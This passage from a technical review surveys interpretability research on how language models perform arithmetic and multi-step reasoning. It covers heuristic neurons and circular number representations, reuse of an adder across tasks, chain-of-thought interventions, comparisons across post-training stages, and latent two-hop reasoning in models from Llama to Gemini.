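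Researchers still disagree about whether the combination covers enough inputs to count as a latent program. Llama 3.1 8B comes close for numbers below 100, with about 200 errors in 10,000 sums. GPT-J makes about 1,950 errors and has at best a noisy version of such a program.

If the model's heuristics covered only some problems, we would expect it to fail where few of them apply. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B had got right with 50 it had got wrong. The failed problems had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, but together these neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer. The sample and the difference are too small to be conclusive, but this looks more like a general method that is sometimes imprecise than like one with gaps.

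The wrong answers themselves are also informative, because different mechanisms should fail in different ways:

| Mechanism | Where it would fail | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sums | On pairs that are rare in the training data | At no fixed distance from the right one |
| Carrying, with some carries lost | Where the last digits add up to 10 or more | 10 too small |
| Rough size plus exact last digit | Where the estimated size is off by more than 5 | 10 too large or too small |

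Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly 10 too small and 27.9% are exactly 10 too large. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too small were not especially common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, so lost carries are an unlikely cause.

The circles explain the pattern well because the periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide 10, so two answers that differ by 10 are at the same point on three of the four circles. If an answer's score were the simple sum of the cosines of its angles from the right answer on each circle, the right answer would score 4, an answer off by 10 would score 3.81, and an answer off by 1 would score only 1.12. GPT-J's errors therefore fit both the helix and the two-path account much better than they fit stored sums or a faulty carry procedure.

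Predicting which sums a model gets wrong would be an even better test. The faithfulness figure of 0.96 doesn't measure this, because Nikankin and colleagues calculated it only on problems the models had answered correctly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) show that testing only on correct answers can be misleading. They studied circuits, the parts of a model that supposedly perform a task, in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. With everything outside the circuit averaged, the circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. An explanation of how a model adds could likewise match its correct answers but fail to predict its errors.

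These results concern numbers that fit into one token. Numbers up to 999 form at most a million pairs, so even a perfect program of this kind would cover only a finite table. Longer numbers take several tokens, and a model would need some way to pass information between them. Nikankin and colleagues also caution that a model with one token per digit might work quite differently.

### One adder for months, words and code

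A model that has learned a general procedure should be able to use it in different tasks. Feucht and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama 3.1 8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could in principle move six places around it.

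As evidence, the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from a months question into a plain addition problem, and the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases. They counted answers that were exactly 100 too high as correct, such as 114 instead of 14, perhaps because months questions never involve the hundreds digit. The model never answered with a month. Months questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers.

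The model computes the correct sum for some questions about months that it gets wrong. For questions like "twenty months after October", copying the activations produced the right sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the model gets every question right when the sum is at most 12, but only 36.3% overall when sums go up to 96. Fine-tuning on the task sharpened the existing circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

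This is about the strongest evidence for a reusable procedure in a large pretrained model, because the same neurons do the same job in different tasks and the interventions have specific, predicted results. Feucht and colleagues could also change the model's answers about months by moving its activations along the circles, but only after scaling the circles up tenfold. This is an important weakness and, as Goodfire acknowledges, it leaves the account incomplete.

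Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether models use the same heuristic neurons when a problem is stated in different ways. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Accuracy varied widely with the format, and Llama 3 8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems.

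Even so, the most important neurons overlapped considerably between formats. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the performance, and removing them destroyed it. The researchers then took calculations that a model got right in one format but wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, whereas copying activations from randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

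Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activation states of one shared circuit. That may be right, but the transfer experiment is weaker evidence for it than the percentages make it seem. They copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and a probe can read the answer from about layer 19, so the copied activations may have contained the finished answer. The experiment shows that the formats share the last steps that produce the output. The failed run could still have gone wrong earlier, for example in interpreting the word problem.

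The neurons' roles were also less stable than the title implies. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons were assigned exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, though the sets overlapped much more than expected by chance.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from circuits in five models. A model uses similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different one to spell out the expression without calculating it. The circuits for arithmetic also overlap little with those for grammar. The circuit a model uses therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the words or symbols in the input.

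### Results that the model never writes

In the months questions, the sum is an intermediate result that never appears in the text. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar hidden step in a factual question. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and its features for Texas are active before it answers. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin could not explain this change. The researchers also found such an association, so the model uses it and the two-step procedure at the same time.

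For the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9 and also activate features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. Other features, which recognise the type of expression, favour the second effect. The addition step can therefore be part of a longer calculation. The evidence is weaker than for the Texas example because it comes mainly from the graph.

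### When sound and faulty mechanisms compete

The two routes to Austin lead to the same answer, but other parallel mechanisms can conflict. *Failure by Interference* (Rai et al., 2025) investigates why language models make mistakes with parentheses in code. After `print(str(int(5`, for example, the model has to close three parentheses.

The study finds that in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, many attention heads and neurons contribute separately to the choice of the next token. Some promote the right number of parentheses across a wide range of inputs. Others promote the right token only some of the time and a wrong one otherwise. An error occurs when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. When the researchers strengthened the contributions of the reliable components, the accuracy of some models rose from 0% to nearly 100%. The same method improved arithmetic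 by up to about 20%.

A model can thus fail a task completely even though parts of it compute the right answer. This does not mean the unmodified model has a working program, since the researchers had to know which components to strengthen. As in the case where a model computed the correct sum but gave the wrong month, the model has a useful procedure but doesn't use its result reliably.

Standard methods for finding circuits can hide such a mixture. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, combined addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. The two tasks use different mechanisms in Llama 3.1 8B, and the circuit for one performs poorly on the other. A search on the combined data still returned a single circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the same as the circuit for addition alone, and 0.70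 on the box questions. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that a model uses only one mechanism.

Models can also use different circuits for variants of the same task. Across four tasks and three models, each variant's circuit worked for the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. For addition, at least one of the two circuits worked for the other variant in all five pairs, which fits the idea of a shared adder.

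### Which documents teach a procedure

Another approach is to ask which parts of the training data a model's answers depend on. In principle, one could remove a document, train the model again and compare the answers, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the effect from gradients. If θ stands for the weights, f(θ) for the log probability of an answer and L(z, θ) for the model's error on document z, the influence of z is

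$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta).$$

The last factor gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. The matrix H describes how sharply the total training error curves in each direction, and its inverse converts that push into an estimated change in the weights. The first factor shows how that change would affect the answer. A large positive value means that counting the document more heavily in training would make the answer more likely.

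In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied this method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked five million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on the models' answers to factual and mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

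For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents were mostly different for each question. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. A document that was influential for one slope question tended to be influential for slope questions with different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to solve such problems, with a formula or code.

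This is evidence against the view that models answer such questions by retrieving stored solutions. It fits Cook and colleagues' finding that a model can sometimes run a program after training only on its source code. But the influence of these documents does not prove that the weights contain a procedure. The models wrote out their reasoning, so a document with the formula for a slope may only have taught them to write that formula, while some other mechanism does the calculation. A document that taught a rough rule for slopes would also influence the answers to many slope questions. The method only approximates influence. The five million documents are also a small sample of the training data, and the rest may include documents with the exact answers.

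Influence functions and the study of neurons address different questions, and none of these studies combines them. One could train two small language models on the same text, but with worked additions removed for one of them, and check whether both develop neurons like the 28 in Llama. This would directly test whether worked additions produce the mechanism or only affect how the model writes about addition.

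## What written steps do in models trained to reason

Developers train current reasoning models to write many steps before they answer. Researchers can change the values in these steps to test whether a model uses them. If the developers have published versions of the model from several stages of post-training, researchers can also test what each stage changed.

### Changing a value in the text

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned the small open-weight model Qwen-2.5-1.5B on two tasks with written steps. One was schoolbook multiplication, digit by digit. In the other, the model had to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers W, moving only right or down. Its written steps fill in a second grid, B, with the best sum that any path can reach at each cell:

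$$B_{i,j} = \max(B_{i-1,j},\ B_{i,j-1}) + W_{i,j}.$$

If the cell above holds 20, the cell to the left holds 56, and the number in the original grid is 61, the new cell is 56 + 61 = 117.

The model trained on answers alone began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers, but with written steps it was nearly perfect. Zhu and colleagues then removed words such as "digit" and "carry" from the traces, leaving only numbers and symbols, and a model trained on these did at least as well. Replacing each single-digit multiplication with one vector that encoded its digit and carry also made almost no difference. The useful part of the text is evidently the intermediate values. But in the grid task, when each vector replaced two neighbouring cells, so that up to three operations separated one vector from the next, accuracy on the larger values fell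 to nearly zero.

To test whether the model uses the intermediate values, Zhu and colleagues stopped it partway through a problem, replaced one number with a random one, and let it continue. In 8493 × 7, multiplying the units gives 21, so the model writes the digit 1 and carries 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the tens became 63 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451. On multiplication, the model's output matched an exact calculation from the changed value in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74%, and the rate was higher on the grid task.

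Nearly half of the 2,616 failures (1,291) were shortcuts, usually in multiplications by 0 or 1. For example, when Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 in 7967 × 1000, the model adjusted the next digit as expected but still gave the product as 7,967,000, which conflicted with the digits it had written. Another 496 failures also had a product that conflicted with the written digits. Some of these may have a similar cause, since the model can probably multiply a four-digit number by a single digit without any steps.

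The model therefore uses most but not all of the values it writes. It trained on error-free traces in one fixed format, so training did not require it to check a carry before using it. A model trained on its own mistakes might behave differently.

### The state in the text and the rules in the weights

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, examined what the network itself contributes to each written step. They trained GPT-2-style models on automata with 60 states. In the simplest, the input is a list of numbers, and the state is their running total modulo 60. The model reads the whole list and then writes the state reached after each number. With written steps, it learned to process lists with 100 times as many numbers as it had layers, while transformers without written steps failed on long lists.

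Each step depends only on the current input and the previous state, so there are 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible pairs of input and state, and 60 of them lead to each resulting state. Causal interventions showed that the last few feed-forward networks contribute most to computing the resulting state. Zhang and colleagues could match each of 90% of the neurons in the last layer to one resulting state, because each neuron responded mainly to pairs that lead to that state. The latent program is thus a table of transitions spread over many neurons, and the text holds the state.

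The model still wrote the right next state when the researchers corrupted older states in the text, but its accuracy fell to 1.7% when they corrupted the most recent one. This is consistent with a model that continues from the written state, but random guessing among 60 states would also give 1.7%. The researchers counted only how often the model wrote the original right answer, so the result doesn't show that it wrote the state that follows from the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with changed carries is better evidence that models continue from a wrong value in the text.

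After Zhang and colleagues added corrupted states to the training data, accuracy in the same test rose to 89.6%. Probes suggested that the model now recovered the true previous state from its activations. Training data therefore affects how much a model relies on its own text.

The table of transitions should work for lists of any length. But a transformer trained on lists of up to 20 inputs got 99% of lists right at length 20, 53% at length 23, and none at length 30. A recurrent network, which updates a fixed internal state as it reads, made no errors at any of these lengths. The transformer may be failing to track its position in the text, as CWM did with long Python traces.

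### What training on traces could improve

Training on traces could improve a model's answers in at least three ways. It could build new procedures in the weights, which should also help when the model answers without writing steps. It could teach the model to use its existing procedures better, for example by checking a result at the right moment. Or it could teach the model to write better steps, which should also help any similar model that reads them. A benchmark score combines these effects, but comparing several versions of one model can partly separate them.

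*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tests three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which the model's developers published after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning. Dalton gave each version 384 additions of numbers with two, four or six digits, asking once for only the answer and once for steps. The comparison includes only problems on which a version finished both responses within 2,048 tokens.

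| Version | Problems compared | Answer only | With written steps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | +5.0 |
| Preference | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 |
| Final | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | +6.2 |

Only the final version's gain is statistically significant, but it may not benefit more from steps than the supervised version does. On the 290 problems that both versions completed, steps added 6.2 points for the final version and 2.4 for the supervised one. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.8-point difference runs from −2.1 to 9.7, which includes zero.

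When they answered immediately, the two versions were almost equally accurate on the same 290 problems, at 86.9% and 86.6%. The apparent improvement in the table, from 79.1% to 86.9%, is mostly due to which problems dropped out. The final version often failed to stop writing on long problems, and only 63 of its 128 six-digit problems remain. These results give little sign that the later training gave the model a better internal procedure for addition, at least on the problems it could finish.

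Stored answers probably do not explain most of the four- and six-digit results. Dalton searched nearly 2.6 million post-training records and found only one of the 98 distinct four-digit sums, 9999 + 1, and none of the six-digit ones. But the models' procedure was fragile. When they had to write the answer starting with the units digit, the order in which the schoolbook method produces digits, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 22.7% for the supervised version and from 85.9% to 56.9% for the final one. These figures combine responses with and without steps, and the two digit orders were tested on different problems. The units-first format is also unfamiliar, so some errors may be failures to reverse a correct answer.

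### Carries that a probe can read but nobody can control

Dalton also trained linear probes to read carries from the activations of the supervised and final versions. At the end of the problem, before the model had written any steps, the probes identified the carry into a column with 71.1% accuracy in the supervised version and 73.8% in the final one. Always guessing the more common case would give 57.3%. Two-thirds of the way through the written steps, accuracy had fallen to 57.2% and 60.8%.

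Carries are therefore about equally readable in the two versions, but not very readable in either. The probes were trained on at most 192 problems to predict the carry from 4,096 activations, so better probes might be more accurate. The original probes could also have predicted many carries from the sizes of the digits.

For the interventions, Dalton chose pairs of four-digit problems in which changing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, just as losing the carry in 57 + 68 turns 125 into 115. Dalton counted an intervention as a success only if the model gave the complete predicted answer.

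Dalton tried three methods:

- **Moving along the probe's direction.** This shifts an activation towards the typical value for the opposite carry. It had no more effect than moving the same distance in random directions.
- **Swapping a learned part of the activations.** Training on 1,024 pairs searched for the part of the activations that, when swapped between two problems, would swap their carries. On 64 held-out pairs, this gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the supervised version and 12.5% for the final one, which is one pair and eight pairs.
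- **Copying activations directly.** Dalton replaced the activations at the eight tokens before the relevant column with those from the other problem. This never produced the predicted answer on the 64 test pairs.

The models may still compute carries despite these failures. Dalton notes that the carry could be spread over many tokens and layers, or encoded nonlinearly. The set-up of the swapping experiment suggests a simpler reason. The written column-by-column work had already recorded the carry, for example as "write 5 and carry 1", so the model could still read it from there even when the activations a few tokens further on were swapped. Changing the written carry as well as the activations would test this.

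### Exchanging steps between versions

The most informative experiment separates how well a model writes steps from how well it uses them. Dalton took 77 problems for which all three versions of the model had written complete steps. He gave each version the steps written by the others, presented as its own, and had it give the final answer. With the same steps, the three versions did about equally well. All three did better with steps from the final version than with steps from either earlier one.

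A separate test on 100 easier problems, with two or four digits, gives exact figures:

| Version that answers | No steps | Steps from the supervised version | Steps from the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final | 98% | 91% | 95% |

The final version's advantage therefore comes more from the steps it writes than from how it uses the steps it is given. But its steps may be better mainly because they contain fewer mistakes. The supervised version's own steps had led to the right answer on 90 of these problems, and the final version's on 97, so whichever version received the steps mostly reached the same answer as the version that wrote them. The receiving version may have calculated that answer from the steps or simply put together the digits they contained.

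The written steps reduced accuracy on these problems. On ten of them, both versions were right without steps, but the supervised version had written steps that led to a wrong answer. When both were given these steps, the supervised version repeated the wrong answer all ten times, while the final version repeated it seven times and was right three times. Written steps can therefore override a correct calculation the model can do internally. With only ten problems, it is hard to say whether the later training made the model less likely to repeat such errors.

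Dalton also interrupted the steps at various points and asked for the answer. The versions were often right before the first step, were right much less often once the steps had begun, and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of attempts had reached a right answer that stayed right at every later interruption. This makes it unlikely that the models merely settle on an answer at the start and then write steps to fit it, though an interrupted model may just report the partial result it was working on.

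### Blocking access to a written step

Rather than change a step, one can prevent the model from reading it. Dalton divided each trace into units, such as a heading, a bullet point or a sentence. For each unit i, the model processed the same text again, but no later token could attend to that unit in any layer. The effect on a later unit j is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities,

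$$D(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t \in T_j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P^{\text{normal}}_t \,\|\, P^{\text{blocked}}_t\right),$$

where $T_j$ is the set of token positions in unit j. The importance of unit i is its largest effect on any later unit or on the answer:

$$\mathrm{importance}(i) = \max\left(\max_{j>i} D(i \to j),\ D(i \to \text{answer})\right).$$

Units that add in a carry had higher importance in the preference and final versions than in the supervised one. Units that repeat the problem or only contain formatting scored low in all three. The average effect on the next unit rose from 0.75 in the supervised version to 1.32 in the preference version and 1.42 in the final one, so most of the increase came with preference tuning. But the preference version was no more accurate with steps than without, which shows that a model can depend strongly on its text without using it well. Part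 of the increase may also come from the later versions making more confident predictions, which can change more by this measure.

In a further experiment, each version continued from the same text by the final version and wrote new steps while the block remained in place. Blocking only the unit that adds in the carry did little more than blocking a random unit, probably because the model could still find the carry in the unit before. Blocking both the unit that produces the carry and the unit that uses it had a large effect:

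| Version | Right answers, nothing blocked | Random pair blocked | Carry pair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| Preference | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

Dalton's main measure was whether the digit in the affected column changed. Only the final version showed a clear effect on this measure beyond that of blocking random pairs. But blocking carry pairs lowered the share of right answers more than blocking random pairs did, by 32 percentage points for the supervised version and 25 for the final one, so the dependence on written carries probably didn't begin with reinforcement learning. The experiment covered only 51 problems, and blocking a carry pair removed more than the value of one carry, since it also changed other digits and made the later versions fail to finish more often.

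### Does reinforcement learning add procedures?

Dalton's results fit the view that later training mostly draws on abilities the model already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used nine pairs of models, each with a base model that had no post-training for reasoning and a reasoning model made from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, four with supervised fine-tuning on traces from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 (distillation), and one with both.

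The researchers tried to turn each base model into its reasoning counterpart without changing its weights:

1. They grouped the sentences in the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 types by their activations. A type might be checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each type, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its activations.
3. They let the base model write a solution while the reasoning model ran alongside. Where the two would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

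They measured success as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where A is accuracy. For the largest pair trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy on GSM8K was 69.5% for the base model, 95.5% for the hybrid and 97.2% for the reasoning model, a recovery of about 94%. Across three sets of mathematics problems, recovery averaged 76% for the models trained with reinforcement learning but only 11% for the distilled ones. In the first group, the vectors affected just 5% to 12% of the tokens. Choosing the type of vector at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs tested.

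Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning is fairly well supported, although the hybrid model gets more help from the reasoning model than the paper's title suggests. The reasoning model runs throughout and decides where to intervene, and the vectors were trained to reproduce its tokens. "Mechanism" here means a kind of behaviour, such as checking a result, so pushing a base model into checking its work doesn't show that it has a sound procedure for doing so. The evidence about distillation is weaker because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, low recovery could also mean that their method failed to find the right vectors.

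Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

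With p = 1% and 128 attempts, this is 72%.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because the base model produced at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved. The base models could also already produce the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes good solutions more likely but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Like Venhoff and colleagues, they found that distillation can add new reasoning patterns.

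This is good evidence that the trained models did not invent new methods for these benchmarks, but solving a problem once in 128 attempts is a weak sense of "ability", because a latent program has to work reliably. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and training raises the reliability of each step from 95% to 99%. The chance of getting every step right rises from 8% to 61%, but the base model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 128 attempts, so Yue and colleagues' measure would show no new ability. If the solution took 200 steps, the base model would have only about a 0.4% chance of succeeding within 128 attempts, while the trained model would succeed in 13% of single attempts, so the same improvement would look like a new ability.

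The strongest replies therefore test longer or unfamiliar combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on problems that each combine two existing ones. On combinations of three, deeper than any in this training, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. *Composition-RL* also cites a controlled experiment on artificial tasks in which training on combinations produced new reasoning skills. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. But the *Composition-RL* figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't rule out that the original model could have solved the same problems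 with many more attempts.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of models' solutions to Countdown, a game of reaching a target from given numbers using arithmetic. They drew each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and produce trees of shapes they had not trained on. This suggests that the models had learned to reuse smaller calculations in new combinations.

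The models learned shallow, balanced trees such as (2 + 5) × (10 − 7) before deep, one-sided ones. They remained weak on trees that lean to the right, such as 2 × (10 − (7 − 5)), even compared with other trees of the same depth. A general search procedure should not depend on which way a tree leans. Perhaps the models struggle because they have to write the 2 before any of the calculation it multiplies.

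Park and colleagues' results strongly suggest that reinforcement learning does more than make a model repeat solutions it has already seen. The models might have learned better internal calculations or better ways to write out a search, and the results don't show which. Giving the trained model's partial solutions to the original model, as Dalton did with addition, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the original model could finish them as well as the trained model does, the improvement would mostly be in how the trained model writes out its search.

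## How much large models can work out without writing steps

A model that has to answer immediately can't write down intermediate results. If it still solves a problem that takes several steps, it must have either done those steps in its hidden activations or used a shortcut that avoids them. Testing models this way requires only questions and answers, so researchers can also test commercial models whose weights they can't inspect.

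When a model skips the intermediate steps, it usually relies on a link between question and answer that it memorised in training. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Answering it is meant to take two steps, first finding her birth year, 1984, and then finding that year's host, the United States. But Johansson is American, and "United States" is a common answer to questions about countries, so a model could answer correctly without having learned when she was born.

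### Questions without a memorised link

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found how common the problem is. In an older set of two-hop questions about celebrities, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a public training corpus for 85% of the questions. They therefore built a new set:

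1. They took pairs of linked facts from the database Wikidata, choosing kinds of facts that ordinary text rarely combines. They dropped names that give away the middle fact, such as "University of Washington".
2. They turned the pairs into about 100,000 test cases.
3. They discarded every case whose subject and answer appeared in the same document anywhere in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. This left 7,232 cases.
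4. For each model, they counted only questions for which it knew both facts separately. They left out questions that it could still answer with the subject removed ("In the year the person was born..."), and those where it wrote down the middle fact first.

GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 92.8% when it could write out steps. The best of the 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 8.4%. On a similar set without these precautions, scores were about three times as high.

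GPT-4o answered 84.5% of questions correctly when the middle fact was a country, as in "the national anthem of the country where this university is located", but only 5.7% when it was a year. The overall average is low because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions used years and only 166 used countries. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. Models may also do better on countries because predicting ordinary text about a university often requires knowing its country, while predicting text about a person rarely requires knowing their exact year of birth.

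The 4.8 billion documents are a substitute for the models' actual training data, which most developers keep secret. For the small open model OLMo 7B, the researchers could check the actual data, and they found 13 questions that it answered correctly at some point in training even though the subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. In 12 of these cases, the model learned the two separate facts before it began to answer the combined question correctly. This is good evidence that it combined the facts, but the 13 questions were among 110 for which it had learned both facts.

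### Combining invented facts

Testing models on invented facts avoids the problem of not knowing what was in their training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 two-fact chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a city). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on every fact in 30 different wordings. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both directly and with written steps. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains.

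All four models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The two open models also gave the right city almost the same probability as a city from a randomly chosen test question.

The observed accuracy was far lower than expected if the model failed only because facts were in the wrong layers. As in the small networks that chained facts, Hay's birthplace has to be in a later layer than her marriage to Russ. If training places facts in random layers, the order should be right about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts twice.

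Balesni and colleagues also tried to make Llama store facts in the order it would need them. They trained only the layers up to layer 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then trained the whole network on two-hop questions. The direct answers stayed close to chance. In a second experiment, they added a training signal that pushed the activations in layer 10 towards the spouse's name. This worked on the training questions, but on new ones the activations didn't contain the right name, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have found the birthplace if it had found the spouse.

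The models did better when the two facts were close together. Llama answered some two-hop questions directly if both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The training result is weak evidence for a two-step procedure, since a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach a direct link between them. The prompt result avoids this problem because the model received the facts without any fine-tuning. Even the ability to combine facts in a prompt seems to develop late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, on short prompts that gave three people's birth years and linked three other people to them by "same year as". The best models got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared after 500 tokens of background text.

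The most convincing success combined an invented fact with a natural one. The researchers taught Llama, for example, that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, which requires knowing that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama got about 20% of the questions right without written steps. It knew the natural fact only about 65% of the time, so it succeeded in roughly three out of ten cases where it could have. No document could have linked Nadia to Odersky. (One set gives her country of birth as Finland, which her surname might suggest, but a surname is no guide to programming languages.)

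### Why the second lookup fails

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model represents Hay differently as an output and as an input. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to produce the name Hay. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to look up a birthplace when it reads the name. To answer where Russ's spouse was born without writing steps, the model would have to use the output representation for the lookup, which training did not prepare it to do. If it writes "Hay" first, the name becomes an input, and the model can look up the birthplace as it was trained to.

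They acknowledge that they can't fully explain why a natural second fact helps. Perhaps pretraining text mentions Scala in so many ways, some of them indirect, that later layers can look up its creator from several different representations. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a result consistent with this. Small models trained from scratch could combine facts only about individuals that had already appeared in combinations during pretraining.

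For natural facts, timing does seem to matter. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews several studies in which models found the middle fact but their higher layers often didn't use it. In one, Biran and others copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance at the second lookup. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). So the layers probably contained the second fact, but the model reached it too late. This doesn't contradict the failure with invented facts, since models may fail on the two kinds of fact for different reasons.

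Llama's procedure evidently depends on where its facts come from. That makes it more like a set of connections between particular kinds of facts than a general program for finding one thing and then looking up a second, which would work on facts from any source.

### Newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested newer ones on questions about natural facts. Without written steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. The questions differ from those of Yang and colleagues, so the 60% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 7.6%. Brauer and colleagues report that Gemini's three-hop score rose from 18% to 34% when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt.

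Arithmetic has improved as well. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models 1,000 problems of each of two kinds. One was the multiplication of two four-digit numbers, and the other was an expression with five to seven nested operations. Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to answer at once, either directly or after counting from 1 to 100. Five of the models show how much the results vary:

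| Model | Nested arithmetic, direct | After counting | Multiplication, direct | After counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

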